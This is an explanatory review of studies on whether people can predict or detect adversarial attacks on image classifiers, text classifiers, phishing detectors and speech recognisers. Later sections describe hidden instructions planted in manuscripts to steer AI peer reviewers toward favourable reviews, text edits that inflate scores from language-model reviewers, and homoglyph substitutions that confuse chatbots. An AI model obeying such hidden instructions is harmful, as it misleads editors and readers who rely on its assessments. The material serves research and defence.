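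People's comments on their predictions suggest that they noticed more than their scores reflect. They commented most often on photographs that the classifier wrongly labeled as baseball, even before they learned its answer. Some of the best performers worked out that the field and the players' uniforms seemed to affect the classifier's answers more than bats and gloves did. Weaker performers found no pattern, and one wrote that the only thing that had changed was "my confusion". People might do better after an hour or a week of practice than after 60 photographs, but an earlier study by the same group also found no learning over several trials.

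### Odd pictures and hard pictures

People may be able to predict errors because they can recognise odd pictures. Meding and colleagues tested part of this idea by asking eight people about a sample of easy, hard and in-between photographs. On average, classifiers were right on 61% of photographs that showed their objects in a normal way, 55% of slightly odd ones and 34% of very odd ones. Accuracy was also lower on cluttered photographs, averaging 64% when there was a clear main subject and 37% when there was none.

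Oddness is therefore a real but weak clue. Someone who expected errors only on the very odd photographs would be right about two thirds of the time, but would miss the errors on normal-looking ones, where 39% of answers were wrong. Errors were unusually common in this sample because the researchers chose equal numbers of easy, hard and in-between photographs. Classifiers also tended to be less accurate when people saw more kinds of object in a photograph, but the correlation of −0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy.

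The photographs that look odd to people can differ from the ones classifiers get wrong, because people's experience differs from classifiers' training data. A dog in sunglasses looks odd to most people, but the internet pictures used to train a model may include thousands of them. Conversely, Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associated leafy branches with the white-headed capuchin, a monkey often photographed among them. A leafy branch looks ordinary, so a person would need to know about that association to expect an error.

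Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Human Understanding for Identifying and Characterizing Image Atypicality*, also point out that a picture people find atypical need not be rare in a model's training data. Their tool therefore gives people some idea of the data by showing, beside each photograph, typical members of its class, a random selection, and similar-looking photographs that may come from other classes. People used the tool to annotate 10,000 photographs and gave reasons such as unusual objects, poor lighting or a strange viewpoint. The photographs they marked as atypical were hard for commercial image-recognition services. The researchers also examined what some of their own models had relied on and found that it largely matched the reasons people had given.

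People's sense of oddness can therefore be quite useful for finding a system's weak points before it goes into use, when a false alarm wastes only a little testing time. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

### The errors that remain

The experiments on people all used classifiers that are now several years old, and there seems to be no comparable test with the leading models of 2025 or 2026. If better models stop making the errors that people can foresee, the remaining errors will be harder to predict, but the evidence on this is indirect.

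In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's test photographs. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that a third of the photographs needed more than one label, and that 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by 5 to 6% for large models that handle both text and images, but by at most 1.2% for conventional classifiers. Part of the rise comes from more lenient scoring, since any of a photograph's valid labels now counts as correct. But a good share of the text-and-image models' apparent errors must have been acceptable answers. To predict those "errors", a person would have had to guess where the original labellers had gone wrong.

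Some of the genuine disagreements are also too hard for most people to settle. One snake was labeled "Saharan horned viper", and the team established that it was a sidewinder only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. In an earlier case study of difficult photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the team's trained annotators, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own about half the time. People can hardly predict a machine's errors on photographs they are just as likely to get wrong themselves.

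Recent models still have trouble with strange scenes. Sivakumar and colleagues started with plain captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly." Over three rounds, a language model added unusual details to the captions, and an image generator turned them into pictures. One picture showed a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny planets. A separate program checked that the dragonfly was still visible. In each round, the team kept the picture that gave a weaker model the most trouble.

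The accuracy of image classifiers fell by about 45% on these pictures, and that of recent models that answer questions about images fell by about 23%. Pictures selected to be hard for ResNet-50 were also hard for classifiers with different designs and training. Nobody asked people to predict the errors, but a picture of a dragonfly among planets would make many of them doubt the machine. People may therefore still be able to foresee some errors on bizarre scenes, even if errors on ordinary photographs increasingly depend on distinctions that only a specialist could make.

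## Which images fool people as well as machines?

For many pictures that mislead both people and machines, it is unclear whether the person made an error or the picture now belongs to a different class. A person who answers "crocodile" to an altered photograph of a banana has been fooled if the only change is faint speckle, but is correct if someone has repainted the photograph to show a crocodile. The unclear pictures lie between these extremes.

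Researchers need a rule to decide the true class of an altered picture. Elsayed and colleagues used the label of the clean original. People can be wrong under that rule, but it gives absurd results when the change has replaced the object. Others use the label that most people give the altered picture, which means that people as a group can never be wrong. The best rule depends on what the picture is for. For a lung scan, the right answer depends on the patient's lung, even if an attacker has altered the file.

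### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that people almost certainly have no adversarial examples in the strict sense used for machines. In that sense, an attacker must be able to take any picture the viewer classifies correctly and, with a tiny change, make the viewer put it in any wrong class the attacker chose in advance.

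They got ResNet-50 to label a photograph of bananas "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile" by changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. They believe that no change of that size would make a person classify the bananas as a crocodile, and they call this the crocodile conjecture. Their main reason is that people rely heavily on shape, and tiny changes to pixel values cannot alter an object's outline much.

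People do misread some pictures, but Wichmann and Geirhos don't count these as adversarial examples. Some are photographs so hard that everyone makes mistakes on them. The two like the ImageNet-A collection of such photographs but object to the name "natural adversarial examples". Other pictures are ambiguous, like the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Visual illusions depend on a particular arrangement, such as the notched discs that make people see a triangle between them. All these errors depend on special pictures, whereas an attacker can fool a machine with almost any picture.

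These exclusions follow from the definition, so they are weak evidence of how safe people are. An attacker who needs only one misleading picture doesn't need a method that works on every picture. People could have no adversarial examples in this strict sense and still make plenty of mistakes that an attacker can exploit.

Wichmann and Geirhos say they would love to be proved wrong, and they describe an experiment that could do it. People would see the altered bananas in the centre of their vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, then choose between "banana" and "crocodile". Wichmann and Geirhos don't accept the study of brief glimpses by Elsayed and colleagues as a counterexample, because it used larger perturbations and pairs of similar classes, and people were right only about 75% of the time even before the images were perturbed.

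The conjecture doesn't specify how many "crocodile" answers would refute it. This matters because Veerabadran and colleagues found a weak bias at ε = 2, slightly below the conjecture's limit. But they found a two-point preference between near-identical pictures, which is very different from the conjecture's case of classifying bananas as a crocodile.

### Perturbations designed with hardened networks

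Larger changes can mislead most people if the attacker designs them with an adversarially trained network. Such a network mostly ignores faint speckle, so the attacker must alter features that people are also more likely to use.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this on 119 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The researchers made the perturbations with four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained to different degrees.

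The researchers limited the total size of each perturbation instead of the change to any one pixel value. They measured this size, or length, by putting all pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, squaring the change in each value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by a length of about 130. The researchers concentrated on lengths up to 30, because random noise within that limit does not change people's answers.

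At a length of 30, perturbations from one of the hardened networks made people abandon the original class in about 90% of their answers, while those from the ordinary network had almost no effect. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target class, up to the same length, did not get people to choose that class.

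The attack also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target 55% of the time. The rate was 70% when the researchers started with pure noise. But noise contains no object to compete with the target, and the resulting pictures were often unconvincing. Showing the pictures for between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste probably doesn't explain the effect. People typically needed perturbations about twice as strong as a second hardened network did for the same effect.

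The crocodile conjecture may still be true despite these results. A 224 by 224 picture has 150,528 values, so changing every one by the conjecture's full 1% produces a change of length 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. Gaziv and colleagues allowed nearly eight times that length, and they estimate that people chose the target class more than 10% of the time only once the length reached about 9. Still, this means that changes a little over twice the conjecture's limit can influence people if a hardened network designs them.

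The researchers call these short routes from one perceived class to another "wormholes". They don't know whether every picture has one, or whether a route leads from each picture to every other class. The 60% success rate suggests that some classes can't be reached, at least with the networks they used.

### Strong effects in a monkey's brain

In the follow-up study *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) measured brain activity directly, using electrodes placed in the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques. This region is the highest stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition.

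On the first day of each experiment, the team recorded how a small group of sites, typically ten, responded to natural photographs. Overnight, they fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses and used it to design a separate perturbation for each photograph in a new set. They aimed to raise activity at chosen sites, or in a chosen pattern across several sites, without affecting anything else. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the clean and altered photographs.

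Activity typically rose by 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction. Nearly all responses to ordinary photographs fall within a range of about four standard deviations. At one site, clean photographs produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes a second, while their altered versions produced 514 on average. The intended effect was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects. The network predicted a stronger and more precise effect, so it is an imperfect model of the animals' brains.

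The researchers thought the altered photographs looked nearly the same as the originals, but they did not test what the monkeys saw. They suggest that many different states of this brain region may correspond to the same perception. If so, a perturbation could greatly change the activity there without making the animal mistake a dog for a cat. The experiment is strong evidence that the primate brain is sensitive to small changes to an image, but it can't show whether those changes fool anyone.

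### When an attack spoils the picture

It is harder to say whether the people whose answers differed from the original class 90% of the time were fooled. Those answers were wrong by the original labels, but a perturbation of length 30 can change every value in a 35 by 35 pixel square by half the full range, which is enough to add a small object. In an example from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), a perturbation of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, so a person who answered "pineapple" would not have been fooled.

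The same problem affects the tests researchers use to measure machines' progress. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examines why a decade of work had not produced a robust classifier even for thumbnails. The researchers, who also relabelled attacked thumbnails themselves, trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack at ε = 8, however much computing power goes into training. Even reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

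That is close to the team's estimate for people on the same attacked pictures, which suggests a reason for the plateau. In many of the pictures people got wrong, the attack had removed the right class or made it unrecognisable, so even a perfect classifier could get them right only by luck. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the estimate for people comes from only three labellers, who saw only the pictures the model got wrong.

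The team then removed the 727 pictures it considered invalid. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The removal raised the estimate for people to 96.5% and the score of the team's best model from 73.7% to 79.5%. Invalid pictures therefore account for most of the people's errors but a minority of the model's.

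Some of the invalid pictures had misled people and the model in the same way. The benchmark marks a model wrong for labeling a deer "cat" even if the picture now looks like a cat to people too. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to recover what the photograph originally showed, but it understates how closely the model's judgments match people's.

The 90% figure comes from pictures designed to fool the model, so it doesn't measure how well people withstand attacks. People might do worse on pictures designed to mislead them, as they did in the experiment with nine classes.

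### When people see a change and the machine does not

Making a classifier ignore small changes can also make it ignore changes that matter. For example, an attacker can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 while the classifier still labels it a 3. Tramèr and colleagues call this an invariance-based adversarial example. They define it using an imagined oracle that gives any picture its true label or rejects it as belonging to no class. The attack succeeds if a limited change switches the oracle's label to another real class but leaves the classifier's label the same.

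A panel of 40 people served as the oracle. The team altered handwritten digits in two ways. A program looked for the most similar digit of another class, shifted and rotated it to fit, and made the original resemble it as closely as the limit on changes allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, under the same limit. The team counted a digit's class as changed if at least 70% of the panel agreed on a new label.

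When each pixel could change by up to 30% of the brightness range, the program changed the class of 21% of digits and the researcher changed 26%. At 40%, the program changed 37% and the researcher changed 88%. These limits are far larger than researchers usually allow on photographs, but several teams had built digit classifiers specifically to withstand changes of this size.

One such classifier was mathematically proven to give the correct answer on 87% of test digits under any perturbation within the 40% limit. It kept the original label for 96% of the digits that the program had altered, but it agreed with the panel's labels for only 63% of those digits, and for 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the correct answer never changes within the limit, and the panel's labels contradicted that assumption.

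On digits that the program had altered, within the 40% limit, to change how people read them, an undefended network agreed with the panel 51% of the time, while the hardened networks agreed only 8% to 27% of the time. Networks trained to withstand larger perturbations generally agreed less often. By design, people who label the digits have no trouble with this kind of attack, because the panel's answers define the true class.

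Something similar happens in models that answer questions about pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether five such models could count the legs of birds and mammals in pictures edited to add an extra leg. The models were right 2.12% of the time, and the paper concludes that they relied mostly on memorized knowledge of animals. Models released since then may do better.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) visibly changed photographs enough to destroy the picture while keeping the network confident in the original class. On 32-by-32-pixel photographs, he increased the perturbation to a length of 16, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 74 levels, and the network still gave the original label every time.

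Five people also labelled the pictures. They were right on 85% of clean pictures, 63% of those with an adversarial pattern of length 5, and 8% of those with a pattern of length 16, where they answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The 8% comes from only 12 answers and has an uncertainty range of 0 to 25%, but the decline is too steep to be due to chance. Random noise of the same length reduced people's accuracy to 5%, so it didn't take an adversarial pattern to leave them unable to recognize the object. The adversarial pattern also kept the network certain of its answer.

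If the original label counts as the true class, the network was right on 100% of the pictures that people couldn't identify. But if the true class depends on what people could see, most of the pictures no longer had one, and the network was confidently naming objects that weren't there. The second interpretation seems better, because a different network recognised only 48.5% of the same pictures, and it should have done better if the original objects were still plainly visible. Adversarial training didn't help, since a network trained that way also kept its original answer every time.

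### Pictures on which hardened models disagree

To avoid disputes about the original label, Reznik and colleagues generated new pictures instead of altering existing ones. They used BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. For each picture, they gave two of their four hardened classifiers different targets, chosen from eight classes that included lions, golden retrievers, container ships and race cars. A search program then adjusted 130 numbers until each classifier was confident in its own target.

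The four classifiers form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign two different classes from the eight to the classifiers in a pair. Keeping the three pictures with the strongest disagreement for each combination gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures. All of them contained something that looked like an object, although some were hard to describe.

Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures with no time limit, and ten people saw each picture. Participants chose between the two target classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how well the classifiers predicted a person's choice on pictures made to target those classifiers, and how well the majority choice of the picture's other viewers predicted it. Chance is 50%.

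| Answers included | The four classifiers | Other people's majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| Marked "certain" | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
| On pictures where all ten people agreed | 45.3–54.5% | 100% by definition |

The classifiers did no better on pictures where people were certain or unanimous, which suggests that confusing pictures were not the only reason they failed. Taking the strength of each classifier's preference into account revealed a weak match with people for the two convolutional networks, but no clear match for the other two. People had only two labels to choose from, so their agreement doesn't mean they would all have named the same object without those labels.

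This comparison favors people over machines. Researchers searched for weaknesses in particular classifiers, but nobody can yet search for pictures on which one particular person disagrees with everyone else. Reznik and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that each person's vision may have its own hidden weaknesses of this kind.

A fairer test uses classifiers that the search did not target. When the researchers tested each of the four classifiers on pictures made with the other three, it agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. The 17 additional hardened classifiers agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, all below the 81.3% average agreement between two people. The near-chance result therefore comes partly from weaknesses specific to the targeted classifier, but even classifiers that weren't targeted agree with people less often than people agree with each other. Among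 the 17, the researchers found no sign that the more robust classifiers agreed with people more often.

All of these classifiers were trained against the same kind of perturbation, at ε = 4, and the images covered only eight classes. Classifiers made robust in other ways might do better.

### Why robustness to small changes does not produce human categories

Adversarial training rewards a classifier for keeping its answer the same when a training photograph is changed slightly. At ε = 4, changing every pixel value by the maximum amount moves a photograph a distance of about 6. Two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart, so the training barely constrains the classifier's answers outside a small region around each photograph. Two classifiers can therefore be equally robust within those regions but label the images between them differently. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, pairs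 of the additional classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people.

This also explains how images made with hardened networks can mislead people so effectively even though the networks categorise pictures differently from people. An attacker who wants most viewers to see a dog as a cat needs a network that uses some of the same features people use to recognise cats. The network and people can still differ in the other features they use, and searching for images they categorise differently finds those differences.

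Training against larger perturbations doesn't solve the problem, because a perturbation's length is a poor measure of how much it changes a picture. The perturbation that replaced the goldfinch with a pineapple was no greater in length than random noise that nobody would notice. A classifier that ignores every change of that length will miss the pineapple, but one that doesn't may be fooled by a harmless change of the same length.

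A better measure of distance would place every picture of a goldfinch closer to other pictures of goldfinches than to anything else. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem itself. Anyone who had it could classify a new picture perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest known example.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe geometrically how far machine categories extend beyond human ones. For each class, they consider all the pictures a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting with random noise and adjusting it until the network's confidence passed that threshold, then estimated the number of independent directions in which the samples varied. For a standard network on 32-by-32-pixel pictures,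 the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural photographs of one class varied in only about 10 directions by the same measure.

A set that extends in so many directions comes close to almost every picture. If D is the total number of values in a picture and d is the number of directions in which the set extends, the average squared distance from a random picture to the set is roughly

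(D − d)/6,

plus a correction that depends on the set's size. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and moving within the set can remove this difference in d directions but not in the others. In a simplified model with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. A picture of a dog would then need only a short push to reach the network's "cat" region.

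Across 18 networks, classes with fewer dimensions were associated with higher accuracy under attack, as this account predicts. But even in the most robust networks, the classes had far more dimensions than natural photographs do. The sampled pictures started to resemble their class to a person only for the few classes with the fewest dimensions.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people would also assign many pictures other than natural photographs to a class. They recognise a dog in a cartoon or under a layer of random noise, whatever direction the noise points in. Unlike people, the machines also assign classes to pictures that look like pure noise to a person.

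Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what pictures of each class look like, instead of only how to tell the classes apart. Such classifiers predicted people's judgments better in earlier experiments on digits and thumbnails, but nobody has tested whether they do on pictures like these 1,008.

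## Do people catch manipulated text, web pages and sound?

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by one level without anyone noticing, but a reader could notice even a one-letter change to text. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), changing "film" to "films" made a classifier call a negative review positive.

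An attacker can change the wording slightly while trying to keep the text's meaning and make it sound natural. Attackers can also exploit a difference between what the screen displays and what the machine reads, which can leave the reader nothing to notice.

### Swapped words

Many attacks on text classifiers replace words with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. Researchers usually test them on sentiment classifiers, which label a review as positive or negative. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the original meaning. The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below 4 ("agree"), which the team considered the minimum for a valid attack. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32%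 of GeneticAttack's. Some replacements were merely strange, such as "Gargantuan character interaction" for "Great character interaction".

The team then mixed film reviews altered by TextFooler with unaltered ones and asked people whether each was real or computer-altered. The reviews averaged about 20 words. People flagged 57.0% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the unaltered ones.

In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested nine word-swapping attacks on 378 adults. Each person first read five altered and five unaltered reviews of up to 50 words, in random order. They labelled each review as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They flagged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones, close to the earlier result. When they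 suspected a text, they identified 45% of the changed words. In a separate task, where they knew how many words had changed, they found 52%.

The swaps also made people less likely to choose a review's original label, which they gave to 88.8% of unaltered reviews but only 71.9% of altered ones. For four of the nine attacks, the difference from unaltered reviews was not statistically significant. For two others, BAE and CLARE, people chose the original label 55.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. These two attacks probably changed the meaning of many reviews, in which case the classifier's new answer may have been right.

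Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that many of these texts would not get past a human check. But readers who knew that some texts were altered still missed four in ten of the altered ones and wrongly flagged a fifth of the genuine ones. They flagged 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, not far above the false alarm rate for unaltered texts. Readers seem to notice garbled meaning rather than the alteration itself, so an attack that leaves a text easy to read is much harder to catch.

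The paper also reports, as a surprise, that readers were less suspicious of altered texts in which they saw grammatical errors. This may be a coding mistake. Readers were asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant it had no errors, but the analysis seems to count "yes" as a report of errors. Such a mistake would also explain why readers appeared to report fewer errors when an attack had changed more words, and why the attacks that seemed to have the fewest errors when people read the altered text alone tended to have the most when people compared it with the original. If the answers were reversed, readers flagged 73% of the altered texts they thought ungrammatical and 45% of those they thought grammatical, as one would expect.

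Attackers can make their changes harder to notice, but then they fool the classifier less often. Morris and colleagues modified TextFooler to accept only very close synonyms and to reject any change that introduced a grammatical error. People's accuracy at telling altered film reviews from real ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would score 50%. The attack's success rate on those reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. A rate that low would stop someone who has to get one particular text past the classifier, but not someone who can try thousands of texts and send only the ones that work.

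### When people or language models do the rewriting

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to alter film reviews one word at a time while watching a classifier's response. The participants were told to preserve the meaning and grammar, and they fooled the classifier on 49% of the reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 58% of the successful human versions kept the original sentiment, compared with 82% to 93% for four attack programs. In most comparisons, the human versions that kept it were rated no more or less natural than the programs' versions.

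However, people needed only about 11 queries to the classifier on average to make a successful change that preserved the sentiment, while the programs needed between about 290 and 141,000.

BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of the reviews in the study by Mozes and colleagues, but readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave BAE's texts the original label only 55% of the time. One likely reason is that Mozes and colleagues averaged several people's ratings for each review, which hides individual mistakes. Their reviews were probably also longer, since Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded anything over 50 words. In a long review, readers can still tell what the writer thought from the unchanged sentences.

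Language models can now rewrite a whole passage instead of swapping words, which leaves no single odd word to catch. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, could fool a classifier. The classifier labelled written accounts of personal events as truthful or deceptive, with 78% accuracy. Each attacker had up to ten attempts to make a true account look false or a false one look true, while keeping its meaning and approximate length.

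| Attacker | Made a lie pass as true | Made a truth pass as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

Another 349 people checked whether the rewritten accounts still followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. The language model's versions did about as well as the originals, even though the model was very good at making lies look truthful to the classifier. The human versions did worse, and the researchers discarded the lowest-rated 70 of 293 before calculating the success rates above. As in the earlier study, people changed the meaning more than the machine did. The summaries were too short for the check to catch small changes, and the researchers did not ask the raters whether they suspected tampering.

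Human reviewers are little help in detecting lies, even in unaltered statements. Pfründer and colleagues note that people relying on intuition do barely better than chance, while machine-learning models average about 74% accuracy in a recent meta-analysis. An attacker can also alter a statement to fool the reviewer. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), GPT-4o rewrote each false statement twice, once to seem more truthful to people and once to seem more truthful to a classifier.

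### A few changes in a whole paper

The texts in these studies were short, which made a strange word easier to find. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested people on whole research papers that had been altered to get better scores from language models acting as peer reviewers. The attacks raised the total score by at least one point for 71% to 92% of papers in one collection.

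Thirty-one graduate students who knew the field took part in the human study. They first saw an altered paper beside an unaltered one and had to say which had been manipulated. Then they saw a single altered paper, were told what kind of change to look for, and had to find the paragraph that contained it. They could also answer that they couldn't tell.

| Type of change | Picked the altered paper | Couldn't tell which paper | Found the altered paragraph |
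|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 62% | 55% | 96% |
| Stray punctuation | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| Synonyms (BERT-Attack) | 50% | 72% | 8% |
| Biblical style | 73% | 24% | 21% |

The first and last columns must leave out the people who couldn't tell, because some rows would otherwise add up to more than 100%. The 50% for BERT-Attack therefore seems to come from only eight or nine answers. Of all the people asked, about 14% correctly picked the paper altered by BERT-Attack, and about 52% correctly picked the one with stray punctuation.

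Students found the misspellings much more easily when they knew what to look for. More than half could not say which of two papers contained them, but once they knew to look for spelling, nearly everyone who gave an answer found the right paragraph. Knowing the type of change helped much less with synonyms, since each replacement is a real word that an author might have chosen. Lin and colleagues add that an unwarned reviewer might mistake odd punctuation for ordinary typing errors.

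### When the reader and the machine get different text

People read shapes on a screen, but a language program receives character codes. Two characters can look almost the same and have different codes, and a file can contain text that the page does not display. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) showed that replacing characters with similar-looking ones greatly reduced the accuracy of the best language programs of the time, although people can often read such text with little trouble.

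*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) replaced characters in course problems with look-alikes so that students could still read the problems but chatbots would misinterpret them. Popular newer models recognised many of the look-alikes and substituted the correct characters, but were still confused by others. Some replacements also looked different enough for a careful reader to notice.

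Text that the page doesn't display is harder to catch. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had posted manuscripts online containing hidden instructions for any language model a peer reviewer might use. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such manuscripts. Some instructions were simple demands for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

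One defence of the practice was that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The paper rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors, and a trap would not need to ask for praise. It also points out that authors could remove the instructions after review, leaving no trace in the published version. Elsevier bans reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allows limited use if they disclose it.

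If a hidden instruction does not change how a manuscript looks, people who see only the page cannot detect it by reading more carefully. They will flag manuscripts with and without the instruction equally often, so their detection rate will equal their false alarm rate regardless of their skill or how long they look. The attack on shrunken photographs that Kelly and colleagues tested also relies on a difference between what people see and what the machine receives, but it at least left faint dots in the full-size picture.

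A human check can work only if the person and the machine get the same input. The person must inspect the text the machine receives, or the machine must read only what the page displays. A reviewer who reads a printed manuscript and then gives the file to a chatbot won't see any hidden text that the chatbot receives.

### Fake login pages

Phishing pages imitate a trusted website to steal passwords or payment details. Many security products use classifiers to block them, so an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the visitor. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changes that fool the classifier make a page less convincing to people.

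The researchers recruited 470 people in the United States and showed each one screenshots of 15 web pages, seven genuine and eight fake. For half of the participants, the fakes were ordinary phishing pages. For the others, four of the fakes were pages the researchers had altered to get past their own classifier, and four were pages that criminals had got past a commercial one. Participants rated how legitimate each page looked and explained why.

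| Type of page | Share that people called phishing |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 12–14% |
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| Altered by adding typos | 85% |
| Altered in one of three other ways | 50–56% |
| Real pages that had evaded a commercial classifier | 63% |

The three other alterations were a row of small images at the bottom of the page, a password box that showed the password, and a new background image. None of them significantly changed how well people recognised the page as fake. An attacker can therefore use any of them to get past the classifier without losing potential victims.

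People who correctly labelled an altered page as phishing had seldom noticed the alteration. Only 13% of the explanations that the researchers analysed mentioned the added images, 8% the visible password and 4% the new background. For each of these alterations, roughly half of the explanations came from people who had correctly called the page fake for another reason, such as a login request that made no sense for that company. By contrast, 74% of explanations mentioned typos.

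The size of a change had little to do with whether people mentioned it. A new background covers much of the screen and a typo alters only a few letters, but people already associate bad spelling with fraud, and companies often change their backgrounds. Some participants may well have seen the new background and thought nothing of it. Noticing a change protected people when they took it as a sign of fraud, as they did with typos.

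People judged pages slightly less accurately if they often visited the brand's website, which Yuan and colleagues suspect is due to overconfidence. One participant, who banked with Wells Fargo and had just checked their account, called a fake Wells Fargo page "legitimately legit".

The researchers told participants that the study was about phishing, and more than half of the pages were fake, so people would probably catch fewer fakes in everyday browsing. But participants saw only screenshots, without the web address, which might have helped some of them, and they could not click on anything to test the page.

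### Noise that carries a command

In most attacks on speech recognition, the attacker adds quiet noise to a recording so that the machine transcribes it as different words. A listener may notice the noise and understand the original words but not know what the machine transcribed.

In *SirenAttack* (2019), people listened to 20 normal and 20 altered recordings of spoken commands, replaying them as often as they liked. They recognised 93.5% of the normal recordings and 92.0% of the altered ones, and never heard the wrong command that the machine output. But 38.5% of participants thought the altered recordings were a little noisy, and another 10.5% thought they were noisy.

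*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) tested 25 listeners, mostly young adults in quiet places. They judged 82% of the original recordings to be clean, so the false alarm rate was about 18%. They judged only 2% to 36% of the altered recordings to be clean, depending on the attack. The 36% was for an attack that used a model of human hearing to hide the noise, and listeners still caught nearly two thirds of those recordings. They could still transcribe the original speech and rarely heard any of the words meant for the machine.

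*Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) came closer to testing prediction. Between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal in each of six altered recordings, but none heard the hidden phrase. Even when given a list of possible phrases, at most 8% picked the right one, and about two thirds or more were not sure. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that there were only 25 listeners. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with altered songs, in which about 65% of listeners noticed strange noises but only 2.2% realised that the lyrics had changed.

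Listeners therefore detect these attacks fairly well when asked about sound quality. Outside a listening test, crackle usually comes from a poor connection or a cheap speaker, so someone who hears it has little reason to suspect that a nearby device has received a command.

A system's designers can make the noise easier to hear. *Dompteur* (2021) presents a speech recogniser that forces attackers to put their changes where people can hear them. A listening test confirmed this by comparing successful attacks on this recogniser with attacks on a standard one, using speech, music and birdsong. As with hardened image classifiers, this can help people check the input, but the listener still has to know what the noise means.

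Other attacks start with a spoken command and remove the features that the machine does not need, until people hear only noise. In the original experiments on this "adversarial speech", people mostly could not write down the words, and the researchers described the recordings as unintelligible. Lepori and Firestone retested the recordings with more sensitive tasks. Writing down a sentence requires a listener to recognise nearly all of it, so someone who understands a little can score the same as someone who understands nothing.

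## Do radiologists and passport officers catch manipulated images?

Most people in the experiments so far were lay viewers judging everyday things such as birds, film reviews and login pages. Radiologists and passport officers look at one kind of image for a living, but in tests, years of experience have made little difference to whether they notice a fake. Warning them about fakes has helped more, though suspicious people also doubt genuine images.

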